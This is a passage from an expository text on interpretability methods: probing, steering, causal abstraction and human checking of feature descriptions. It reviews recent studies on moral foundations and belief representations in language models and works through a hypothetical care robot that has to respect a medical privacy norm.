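A selective probe shows at most that the information is there. To find out whether the robot uses it, the engineer has to intervene. She can add the direction v to the activity, with a number α that sets the strength:

h′ = h + αv

Or she can remove whatever part of the activity lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the direction was v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v · h = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Adding v with a strength of 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), which lies further along the direction. Removing the direction from h gives (1.44, −1.08). Multiplying these numbers by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results gives zero, so a probe that reads this direction has nothing left to detect.

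If v represents the aunt's consent and the robot uses v, then adding v when the nephew asks about the tablets should make the robot more likely to tell him, and subtracting v should make it less likely. Neither change should affect its answer to his question about lunch.

A predicted change in behavior doesn't show that v caused it, because a strong push in any direction can disturb a model. For example, a robot that produces gibberish doesn't disclose diagnoses, so an engineer who counted only disclosures would score it as discreet. She should repeat the experiment with many random directions at the same strength. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to v, so pushing along it disturbs the activity just as much but barely changes the probe's output. If adding v raises the probability that the robot tells the nephew by 40 percentage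 points and random directions raise it by 2 on average, then the effect depends on v. If random directions raise it by 35, the experiment mostly shows that any push of that strength changes the robot's behavior.

### Moral foundations in fourteen models

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to morality. Both use Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns. Care is about suffering, fairness about cheating, loyalty about betraying one's group, authority about defying legitimate leaders, and sanctity about degradation.

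*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each was tested in two versions, a *base* version trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used a language model to expand an existing set of one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, to 1,325 scenes, which experts reviewed. About a sixth of the scenes broke a social convention but no moral rule, and these served as the baseline. At every layer, the researchers computed a direction for each moral foundation by subtracting the average activation for the baseline scenes from the average for that foundation's scenes.

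They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored higher on average than the baseline along that foundation's direction, at the layer that separated them best, but the separation was modest. In the median base model, a random post about authority scores higher than a random baseline post about 61% of the time, and for loyalty the figure is 56%. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers chose the best layer using these same posts, so the figures would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. Someone sorting posts with these directions would make a lot of mistakes, although Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as "highly separable".

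At other layers, some directions reversed the expected order. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations, and further training reduced it to 4%. Further training also strengthened the separation for care in that model, but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. A manager therefore can't assume that an inspection's results still hold after the robot's makers update its model.

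The foundations also weren't equally distinct, and loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models. This would matter in the care home if a supervisor told the robot to give the nephew the diagnosis against the aunt's wishes, because faithfulness to her and obedience to staff would then require opposite replies. (Loyalty in the theory is mostly about groups, so faithfulness to one person fits it only loosely.) An engineer looking at a direction that mixed loyalty and authority couldn't tell which was guiding the robot.

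To see what the directions consisted of, Yu and colleagues broke the activity of four models down into features with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to describe each state as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Some features were fairly specific. In one model, separate care features responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. Others had little to do with morality, even though experts had checked the labels and corrected about 8% of them. A feature that counted towards authority responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", which is at best weak evidence of understanding authority. One that counted towards fairness responded to discussions of how good the evidence in a study was.

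### What steering changed

Yu and colleagues then added the foundation directions to the models' activity, a technique called *steering*, and gave the models a questionnaire about moral values. They limited each addition to at most a fifth of the activity's usual size at that layer. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed roughly linearly with the strength of the steering. Steering towards care raised the care score, and steering away from care lowered it.

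The effects weren't large. For the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the slope they report implies a shift of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale at the strongest push. They also tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those that fit well, so a combination counted as a success if even one layer worked.

They checked whether steering had damaged the models by giving 11 of them 2,000 four-option general knowledge questions. No model's score fell by more than 2.25 percentage points within the usual range of steering strengths, though two fell by around 5 points at twice the maximum of that range. The check is useful, but not for the instruction-trained Qwen3 model. It scored 26.45% before any steering, which is hardly better than guessing, so damage from steering would barely lower its score.

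They don't report pushing the models in random directions for comparison. The straight lines make it less likely that the pushes just disrupted the models generally, because damage wouldn't normally raise a score when you push one way and lower it when you push the other. But a questionnaire score can also shift because the model has become more likely to agree with everything, and a random direction might do that too. The researchers also pushed the models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire about values. On the six scales they had singled out, the answers moved as psychologists would predict in 76% of cases. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

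Even if steering acts on a representation of care, the models only rated statements about values. A nurse can rate compassion as extremely important and still gossip about the aunt. To learn anything about the privacy norm, the engineer would have to steer the robot during a conversation with the nephew and record what it tells him.

### Six probes and near-perfect scores

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked whether models distinguish the moral foundations or just detect that a text is about morality. He used three base models from the OLMo family, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and added a sixth foundation, liberty. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. He trained a probe on 32 of the pairs and used it to classify the sentences in the other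 eight as moral or neutral.

Every probe reached 100% at some layer. Reblitz-Richardson warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because even 16 right answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The probes' success at early layers is more worrying for someone who wants to find moral understanding. In the smallest model, they already scored between 94% and 100% at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into a meaning. A probe could reach that score by detecting words like "cruel" or "betrayed", which tend to occur in the moral sentence of a pair and not in the neutral one.

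He trained no control probe on arbitrary labels, but he did train the same kind of probe at different stages of the model's training, which serves part of the same purpose. These probes scored 51% when the model's weights were still random, 73% after 1,000 training steps, and 97% after 5,000. So the probes depended on something the model had learned, although this may have been the meanings of words.

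Reblitz-Richardson was more interested in the angles between the probes' directions, which he measured by their cosine. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines would all be near 1 if the model only detected morality in general, and near 0 if it treated the foundations as unrelated. The average in the smallest model was 0.26, so the directions were mostly distinct but had something in common. For comparison, he trained six probes the same way on other properties, including tense, topic, grammaticality and whether a sentence was positive or negative. Their average cosine was 0.013.

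So moral sentences have something in common for the model that these other properties lack, but it might not be morality. Moral sentences are also more emotional than their neutral partners, and he acknowledges that he didn't run the comparison that would separate morality from emotion. That would require emotional sentences with no moral content, such as one about a woman whose garden has flowered and another about a woman whose roses have died. The care robot's makers would need the same comparison, or they might conclude that the robot represents wrongdoing when it only registers that somebody is upset.

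He also grouped the largest model's activity for moral sentences without using the labels. The groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a measure where a perfect match is 1. A probe can therefore find a distinction even if that distinction accounts for little of the model's activity.

### Dilemmas, and a warning about cause

The privacy norm can conflict with the duty to help someone in danger, so it matters how models represent conflicts. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on 300 dilemmas, each setting two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would have meant hours more agony. About 12% of a typical dilemma's direction lay in the plane formed by the directions for its two foundations, compared with 4% for two foundations that weren't involved.

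He suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself, but he also points out that it may simply reflect the difference between short statements and little stories. When he looked only at the part of the activity that the six foundation probes use, dilemmas and single foundations no longer formed separate groups.

The change from statements to stories caused another problem. Probes trained on plain statements still ranked the moral version of a dilemma above the neutral one more than 95% of the time. But when they were used to classify one text at a time, the probes for authority and loyalty did hardly better than chance, because all the scores had shifted relative to the cutoff. A consent probe trained on written scenes and then connected to a hospital robot could fail in the same way, reporting consent whether or not the patient had given it.

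Finally, Reblitz-Richardson intervened on the directions in the 7-billion-parameter model. Removing a foundation's direction disrupted the model's continuations about that foundation more than those about the others. Adding a direction also had a selective effect, which grew from 0.08 at strength 1 to 3.59 at strength 20. He calls these checks preliminary and uncontrolled, because he didn't compare them with random directions and the largest effects came from pushing the model far outside its normal range. He doesn't claim that the model uses the directions.

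Neither study found the two clusters that the theory's creators expected, with care and fairness in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other, although Reblitz-Richardson's test was too weak to rule them out. Both found loyalty and authority close together. But sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of Yu and colleagues' 14 models, while in Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model it most often paired with care. The studies used different models, sentences and measures, any of which could explain the difference. Until someone explains it, it would be unwise to treat either map of the foundations as the way language models organise morality.

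### Whose belief a state represents

The robot also has to keep people's beliefs apart from the facts. If the nephew thinks his aunt takes vitamins, the robot needs one state for her diabetes and another for his mistaken belief. Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test whether children can do this. In one story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is away. A child who understands Maxi's situation says he will look in the blue cupboard.

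*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave such stories to two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes on parts of their activity. The models appeared to represent the character's belief separately from what the reader knows. These representations also seemed to affect the models' behaviour, including on tasks other than the one used to train the probes. They were better and more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

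An experiment like this depends on the stories in which belief and reality differ. If the nephew is right about the tablets in every scene, a probe for "what the nephew believes" could just be detecting what the tablets are. The same applies to beliefs about beliefs. To find out whether the robot represents the aunt's belief that her nephew knows, the engineer needs scenes in which she is wrong.

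A model may also keep belief and reality apart in a way that a simple probe would miss. The title of *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) suggests that both use the same slot and differ in how information travels to and from it. If that is right, an engineer who probed only the slot might find "vitamins" there and not know whether it represented the nephew's belief or the truth in the robot's model.

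A model may represent people's beliefs well and still not use that representation when it acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that models that correctly predict in words what somebody thinks don't always act on the prediction. A robot could correctly answer that the nephew doesn't know about his aunt's diabetes and, a minute later, remind her in front of him to check her blood sugar.

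### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

An engineer has to decide what a probe should look for before she trains it. She would probably include consent, visitors and emergencies, but she might overlook an inheritance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a list of concepts chosen in advance.

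The *Jacobian lens* is named after the mathematical Jacobian, which records how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how an internal state affects the model's later outputs, on average, over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them.

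Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts work like the *global workspace* in a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, most brain activity is automatic, but a small part of the brain's contents becomes available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that you can describe a plan to go shopping but not how you are keeping your balance. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the reportable states lie in a band of the model's middle layers. They had discussed the work with Lindsey before it was final, and Anthropic revised it partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is well informed but isn't an independent replication.

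Availability for report and reasoning is close to what Semler calls access consciousness, and someone who follows Véliz will say that it has nothing to do with feeling. For the functional account, the lens could help an engineer check the robot's stated reasons. Suppose the robot tells the nephew about the tablets and explains that his aunt had agreed. If "consent" was among the concepts it was ready to put into words when it chose its reply, the explanation is more credible. If the lens showed "friendly" and "insists" instead, the engineer would have a reason to run the scene again with a rude visitor.

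The lens measures average effects, so a state that usually leads the model to mention consent may have had no influence on this particular reply. The lens might also miss a norm that guides the robot but that it couldn't put into words, much as an experienced nurse lowers her voice near visitors without thinking about it. And an engineer who finds the concept "privacy" in the robot's activity learns which topic is active, but not what the robot takes privacy to require.

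### When the mapping does the work

Probes and interventions on single directions can miss how several states work together, so researchers use *causal abstraction* to study this. The engineer proposes an algorithm, for example "answer the nephew if his aunt has consented or urgently needs medical help", and a map that assigns part of the network's activity to each variable in the algorithm. She takes one scene in which the aunt agreed and one in which the aunt refused. She copies the activity assigned to consent in the first scene and pastes it into the second. If the network works like the algorithm, the robot should now answer the nephew. If such swaps have the predicted effect across many pairs of scenes, she concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

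*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that this method can fail badly, although it appears to give much stronger evidence than a probe because it also tests whether the network uses the information. When the researchers allowed the map to be complicated enough, they got nearly perfect matches for all of their models, including those that couldn't do the task and therefore didn't implement an algorithm that solves it.

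The map supplied what the network lacked. A map with enough freedom can be fitted so that each swap uses some pattern of activity that happens to produce the output the algorithm predicts. Similarly, someone who may use a different code for every page can translate the care home's visitors' book into *Hamlet*, but that wouldn't show that the visitors wrote the play.

The problem was much smaller with linear maps. The match followed the model's performance during training and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. But using only linear maps assumes that the network represents things linearly, and it may not. An engineer who allows only simple maps can miss a representation, but if she allows any map, she can find one that the network doesn't have. Causal abstraction provides no rule for deciding which maps to allow. Critics of the method have also pointed out that more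 than one algorithm may fit the same network.

A researcher mapping a network's internal states to a concept can decide how complicated the map may be before seeing the results, and try the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If it fits the untrained copy just as well, the fit reflects the map rather than anything the network learned. She should also be slow to conclude from a failed linear probe that the information is absent. In the Othello network, linear probes read the board almost perfectly once researchers asked whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

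### Vocabulary, norm or situation

Suppose the care robot's makers say they have found "a representation of privacy" in its model. They could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

They may have found that the activity differs between texts about privacy and texts about other subjects. This is a representation of moral vocabulary, or at best of a moral topic. The two studies of moral foundations support claims of this kind, though there is some doubt about whether the models represent morality or emotion. Even this is an achievement for a system that learned only from text, and it is evidence against the view that such models merely repeat phrases. But a robot with only this representation would be in the same state whether the aunt said "You may tell my nephew" or "You may not tell my nephew", because both sentences are about the same topic.

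A representation of the *norm* has to treat those two sentences differently. The engineer would need paired scenes that use nearly the same words but differ in whether the aunt has agreed, and other scenes in which she agrees without the usual words, such as by waving towards her nephew and saying "Go on, then". She should also keep some ways of agreeing out of the probe's training. If a direction still separates consent from refusal in these scenes, and changes what the robot tells visitors far more than random directions do, that is good evidence that the robot represents consent and uses it. To show that the robot represents the norm about diagnoses, she would need the same evidence for visitors and emergencies, and evidence that the robot combines these states correctly. If the direction also works for the bank letter, the robot probably has something more general than a rule about health.

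A representation of the *situation* has to be accurate about this particular aunt on this particular afternoon. The robot could represent the norm perfectly and still fail to track who is in the room, as the taxi model failed to track its position. To check this, the engineer needs labels for what is happening on the ward at each moment, which are much harder to get than labels for scenes she wrote herself.

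None of these studies of morality, belief or verbal report examined a robot. Their models read text, and in both studies of moral foundations the researchers recorded a model's activity while it read a sentence or a short passage. A care robot has to recognise the nephew from a camera image, keep track of him while it fetches the tablets, and hear a sigh over the noise of a television. Any of these could change the model's activity enough to make a probe unreliable, since turning statements into stories was enough to shift the scores. The researchers who studied morality and belief also used models whose weights anyone can download, most of them much smaller than the best current models. If the robot's makers don't release their model's weights, the care home can't repeat the inspection, and the manager has to rely on whatever the makers choose to test.

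## How far human checking can be trusted

Even if a robot's makers open its model to inspection, a person, or a language model standing in for one, still has to say what the internal states represent. Both make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on what the check is supposed to establish.

### Two robots with the same inner workings

Suppose the care home buys two robots with identical connection weights. One comes with a description of each of its internal states, the tests that support each description, and permission to repeat them. The other comes from a bankrupt dealer, with no documentation and a locked memory. At the aunt's bedside, both robots enter the same states and give her nephew the same reply.

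On the functional account, both robots understand the norm equally well, because a description stored in the maker's archive has no effect on what happens inside the robot. If the description were part of the understanding, a fire in the archive could make the first robot stop understanding privacy while it was carrying the tablets.

A state in a robot's network can represent consent even if no person could ever follow how, as long as the part of the network that picks the reply reads the state and relies on it. Someone could object that a representation has to be checkable, whether or not anybody has checked it. The two robots don't refute this, since people could verify the same things in both if they got past the lock. The argument for requiring checkability is that a complicated enough map can match an algorithm even to a network that can't do the task, so the claim that a state represents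 consent means little until we limit the maps. We could allow only the maps people can follow, but a better limit is what the rest of the robot can use.

The undocumented robot can still answer for what it does. If a nurse asks why it kept quiet, it gives the same reasons as its twin. This matters for norms in particular, because we expect anyone who understands a norm to answer for their actions, and a machine that nobody can question may not fully understand one.

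The manager can still refuse to install the second robot. If a nurse has two tablets from the same batch, one in a labelled box and one loose in a drawer, she gives the resident the one from the box, even though she doesn't think the label changes the chemistry. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) gives a reason to be equally careful with machines. We can't assume that a language model represents things much as we do, as we assume of other people, and Moore warns that machines "will make unknown mistakes unless we can interrogate their representations". So the manager has good reason to call the second robot unverified, but not to say that it doesn't understand. If she learned that the two robots were identical, the first robot's papers would cover both.

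### Who judges, and what they see

The engineers who found the consent state know the most about it, but they also named it and want the name to be right. An ethicist can tell consent from acquiescence but has never met the aunt. The night nurse knows what the aunt means by a wave of the hand, though she can't read a probe's output. It makes sense for the engineers to write the description and for people who took no part in their work to test it, including staff and residents, who recognise consent when they see it.

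The most common test is to show people the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this test measures only *recall*, the share of those inputs that fit. The description "two people are in the room" would score perfectly for the consent state, because every scene where the aunt agrees to tell her nephew something has two people in it. Judges therefore also need scenes where the state is weakly active, and scenes that fit the description but don't activate the state.

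A check for the care robot could go like this.

1. The engineers write one sentence saying what the state stands for, and may not change it afterwards.
2. Somebody else chooses the scenes. They include pairs that differ only in consent, and some scenes that the robot got wrong.
3. The judges read the sentence and each scene. Without seeing the robot's answer, they write down whether the state will be active and what the robot will say.
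4. They also predict how the answer would change if an engineer switched the state off.
5. A separate group makes the same predictions without the sentence.
6. Everyone compares the predictions with what the robot did.

The fifth step matters because a well-behaved robot is easy to predict. Anyone who knows the norm will guess that it won't tell the nephew about the diabetes. If judges who read the description predict no better than those who didn't, they have learned nothing about the robot from it. Hiding the answer also matters, because a judge who has just watched the robot keep quiet can make almost any description fit.

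Testing predictions also exposes descriptions that sound right but are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features in language models, which described one feature as being about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description didn't activate the feature, because it responded to one programming language, Dart. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Similarly, a state that an engineer has labelled "privacy" could be responding to the word "confidential" on a form.

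### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges will sometimes agree by luck, especially if both nearly always say yes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

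*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) supplies counts to try it on. A language model and a panel of three psychologists separately judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. That leaves 402 that both rejected, so they agreed on 505 of 723, or 69.8%. The model said yes to 39.6% of the features and the psychologists to 19.1%, so

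pₑ = 0.396 × 0.191 + 0.604 × 0.809 ≈ 0.564

κ = (0.698 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.31

Chance alone would produce most of the 70% agreement. The psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the features that the model accepted. The paper still describes such models as useful assistants. In its final procedure, a psychologist audits the model's labels and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three.

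People can agree much more closely with one another. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged whether explanations of 40 features were good enough to pass, and they agreed on 92.5%, with a kappa of 0.826. They also assigned relation labels but agreed on only 70% of them, so a good kappa on one question doesn't guarantee good agreement on another.

The same raw agreement can be very weak evidence when the thing being judged is rare. Suppose two nurses look at 100 scenes for emergencies and each reports five, but only one scene is on both lists. They agree on 92 scenes. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about 0.16. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) interprets kappa using the conventional Landis–Koch bands, which class 0.16 as slight agreement and 0.826 as almost perfect. Rarity may also help explain why, in *C2R* (2026), three people and a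 language model agreed on 97.3% of predictions about when features would be active, yet the scores calculated from those predictions correlated at only 0.74.

Kappa can't show that the judges are right, because two nurses who misread the aunt's wave in the same way still agree. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a score with the same limitation. A language model decides whether a new explanation of a feature matches an earlier one, so a new explanation can score well by repeating an earlier mistake. The manager should therefore ask how often the judges agreed and how often their predictions came true.

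### How well people and their stand-ins read features

There is surprisingly little evidence about how far human checking can be trusted. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, finds that researchers who study the insides of models use human judges less than researchers in neighbouring fields do. It suggests that this is partly because the work is difficult, expensive and ambiguous. The existing studies are about features of ordinary text and images, which are probably easier to judge than consent.

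People did fairly well in a test that needs no descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used sets of five short texts, four of which activated the same feature, and the judge had to find the one that didn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Across 56 features from a very small language model, human accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% for texts that activated the feature most strongly. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. When two people judged 40 features, their scores correlated at 0.87, though each feature had only three to five trials. The judges were the researchers themselves, so outsiders might do worse.

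People find it easier to name what a feature responds to than to predict how active it will be. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had 16 people work out what two image features responded to and then predict how active each would be in parts of new images. Most of them identified "branches" and "water", but their predictions correlated with the real activity at an average of only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and individuals differed a lot. A language model that read captions instead of seeing the images scored 0.66 and 0.88. The study tested only two features, but it suggests that a judge who can name the robot's consent state may still not know when it will be active.

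Even simple labelling goes wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid online workers to mark which pictures contained a named thing. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, although the researchers had picked clear cases such as lizards. With rare events, this error rate does a lot of damage. Suppose one scene in a hundred contains an emergency, and each judge is wrong 13% of the time. If one judge reports an emergency, the probability that there is one is

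(0.87 × 0.01) / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

If two judges report it, the probability rises to 31%, and if three do, it rises to 75%. This assumes their mistakes are independent, which they won't be if the scene is misleading. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to combine their workers' answers.

Oikarinen and colleagues then compared five automatic methods for describing units, using 100 units from each of two vision networks. The best method's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the units' responses. Errors by the workers probably lowered this figure, but most of the descriptions must have captured only a small part of their unit's behaviour. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that several methods did badly because those methods used only the strongest activations.

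Human judges are slow and costly, so researchers often use a language model instead, and some comparisons support this. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), three graduate students picked which of three sets of texts matched a feature's description, and a statistical test on 100 features favoured using a model for the task. *RouterInterp* (2026) used two human raters per example in a blind test and found no significant difference between how well the raters agreed with each other and how well they agreed with a model, but the study was small and could easily have missed a real difference. The psychologists' rejections are a reason for caution with the care robot, because judging whether a state represents consent seems closer to the judgements they made than to spotting the odd text out.

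### Good scores for random networks

More seriously, explanations of a network that has learned nothing can also score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared language models of up to about 7 billion parameters with versions given random weights. They extracted features from each version with sparse autoencoders, then had a language model describe the features and test the descriptions. In many settings, random networks scored similarly to trained ones. The scores dropped to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got new random numbers.

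Random networks can do this because they pass along which word they have just read. One feature in an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about people, medical equipment or running shoes. A description of such a feature can be accurate and easy to test even though the network has no grasp of what trainers are. An untrained care robot could likewise have a state that responds to the word "consent", and judges would be good at predicting when it was active.

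Heap and colleagues don't conclude that trained networks lack meaningful features. When they measured how many different words activated each feature, features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly didn't. The average explanation score didn't show this difference. The scores also separated trained from random networks better for smaller models.

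The tool that extracts the features can cause the same problem even when the network has been trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of their autoencoders random or close to random. When a language model interpreted the features in place of people, these autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether editing the features changed the network's output as intended, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. So a successful edit doesn't prove that the engineer has found the network's own way of dividing things up.

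Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of them, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. An engineer relying on such a tool might easily find the robot's state for "visitor", which is active every afternoon, and miss the rarer one for "emergency".

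An untrained copy of the robot's model can serve as a control here too. The care home's judges should receive some of the copy's states mixed in with the trained model's, without knowing which are which.

### Agreeing on the reading, disagreeing on the norm

So far every question has had a right answer, since the state either is or isn't active when the aunt nods. Whether a confused resident's nod *ought* to count as consent is a different kind of question, and two nurses may disagree about it even if they agree about what the robot's state registers. If the manager asks only "Does the robot represent consent properly?", a "no" could mean that the judge can't tell what the state registers, or that the judge knows and objects to it.

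She should ask the two questions separately, starting with the predictions, so that disapproval doesn't affect what people predict. She can check the predictions against the robot's behaviour, but she has no similar check for the approvals, so she should report those by group. In an invented example, ten staff and ten relatives judge four things that the robot might treat as consent.

| Situation | Judges who predicted the robot correctly | Staff who approve of what it did | Relatives who approve |
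|---|---|---|---|
| The resident says yes | 19 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A confused resident nods | 18 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| The eldest son agrees for his mother | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| The resident changes the subject | 9 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The judges can tell how the robot will treat a resident's nod, but staff and relatives disagree about what a nod should count for. This is a moral disagreement that more engineering won't settle. Pooling the two groups would hide it, because 11 approvals out of 20 look like general indecision. Approval is similar when a resident changes the subject, at 9 out of 20, but there the judges can't tell what the robot will do. The engineers have more work to do on that case before anyone debates the ethics.

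Kappa is useful for both questions, but a low value means something different in each. Low agreement about predictions suggests that the description is unclear or the judges are careless. If judges disagree about approval, the home may have no settled norm on the point, so the robot can't be faulted for failing to represent one.

Norms also differ between homes. In some communities, people expect the eldest son to hear about his mother's illness before anyone else, perhaps before she does. A robot trained in a home there and moved to the aunt's home would be predictable but would appal the staff. It would still represent the first home's norm correctly, so the target has to name both the community and the norm. Neither a community's agreement nor a proof that the robot obeys the norm makes the norm right. An ethicist or a residents' advocate is most useful for judging whether a norm is right,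 and the manager should record any objection they raise even if all the other judges agree.

Letting language models answer the second question would be risky. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), models and people judged explanations of software failures. They largely agreed about whether an explanation gave the cause, but the models rated about 90% of the explanations brief enough, while the people rated 58% brief enough. The people also disagreed more among themselves about brevity. Brevity is very different from medical privacy, but a model that is too lenient about brevity could well be too lenient about privacy.

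### Sound representations that people can't read

One objection to human checking is that it favours machines that think as we do. Moore builds this preference into his standard by counting a system as understanding only if its internal representation is similar enough to the one a person intended. He applies the standard only to understanding human language and doesn't claim that it covers every kind of understanding. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who calls judging machines against an idealised picture of human performance "anthropofabulation". He recommends tests that are fair to different species, as in animal research.

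Some evidence supports the objection. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that lay judges might prefer simple descriptions to better ones that need expertise. In the automated comparison before their human study, one method scored 0.18 when it had to describe each unit of a network with a single concept and 0.29 when it could use a weighted mixture of about four, which is more accurate but harder to read. In Heap and colleagues' random networks, the features that responded to the fewest words were generally the easiest to explain, so a check that rewards easy explanations can also reward trivial features.

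A privacy norm is a human practice, so a robot that understands it has to draw the line between consent and refusal roughly where people do, but it may find that line in a different way. The small network that adds numbers on a loop gets the right sums by turning the numbers into angles, which no schoolchild does. Researchers recognised this method because they already knew trigonometry, but a sound method that used mathematics nobody has worked out yet would look like noise to them.

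Paulo and Belrose offer a partial solution. They question whether a feature's meaning has to fit into a short phrase, and count a feature as interpretable if people can tell from examples when it will be active. Suppose one of the robot's states combines the aunt's tone of voice, her past choices and how tired she is, and predicts what she wants better than the nurses can, but the robot has no separate state for consent. The judges might learn to predict the combined state from examples even if they have no word for it. If they can't, an engineer could write a small program that reads the state and forecasts the robot's replies, and the judges could check the forecasts. They would then have verified that the state tracks the aunt's wishes and guides what the robot says, which is what human verification requires.

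However, they would know less about the state than about a readable norm. When the robot told the wrong nephew, they could see that the state had been wrong, but they might not know why or which other residents it was wrong about.

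## A worked assessment of the care robot

After people have tested a robot, inspected its states and checked the inspection, someone still has to turn the results into a verdict. Suppose the care home manager has to do this for one robot. The robot's numbers are invented, but figures from named studies are real.

She starts by writing down what she is judging. The system is the robot with its current software and access to the home's consent records, working without a nurse beside it. The target is this home's norm about mentioning diagnoses in front of visitors. Before seeing any results, she decides that the robot has to get both scenes right in at least 80 of 100 pairs.

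| Check | Result | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Single scenes right | 184 of 200 | No figure |
| Pairs with both scenes right | 86 of 100 | Her pass mark of 80 |
| Probe for "a visitor can hear and there is no consent" | 91% of scenes | 63% for a control probe |
| Changing that state alters the act as predicted | 71 of 100 pairs | 6 for a random direction |
| Two judges agree about the probe's readings | 80 of 100 readings | 58 by chance |
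| Visitors who say the robot understands | 90% | No figure |

### The behaviour

The 100 pairs cover five facts, with 20 pairs for each: whether the resident has consented, whom she agreed to tell, the role of the person asking, whether there is an emergency, and the topic. The robot gets both scenes right in 86 pairs, one scene right in 12 and neither in 2, so it gets 184 of the 200 scenes right. In 5 of its 16 mistakes it discloses information it should withhold, and in the other 11 it stays silent needlessly.

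At this level of accuracy, the pair score adds little to the scene score. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) shows which combinations of the two scores are possible. A robot with 184 scenes right must get between 84 and 92 full pairs, while one with 130 right could get between 30 and 65. The paper also proposes a measure called *relative consistency*, the probability that an equally accurate system with randomly scattered mistakes would get no more full pairs than the system being tested. The care robot's 86 full pairs are unremarkable even though its relative consistency is about 99%, because scattered mistakes would produce at least that many about one time in nine. The measure also assumes that all the scenes are equally hard.

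A different set of 100 pairs would give a slightly different score. The robot's true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 91%, so it might fall just short of the pass mark.

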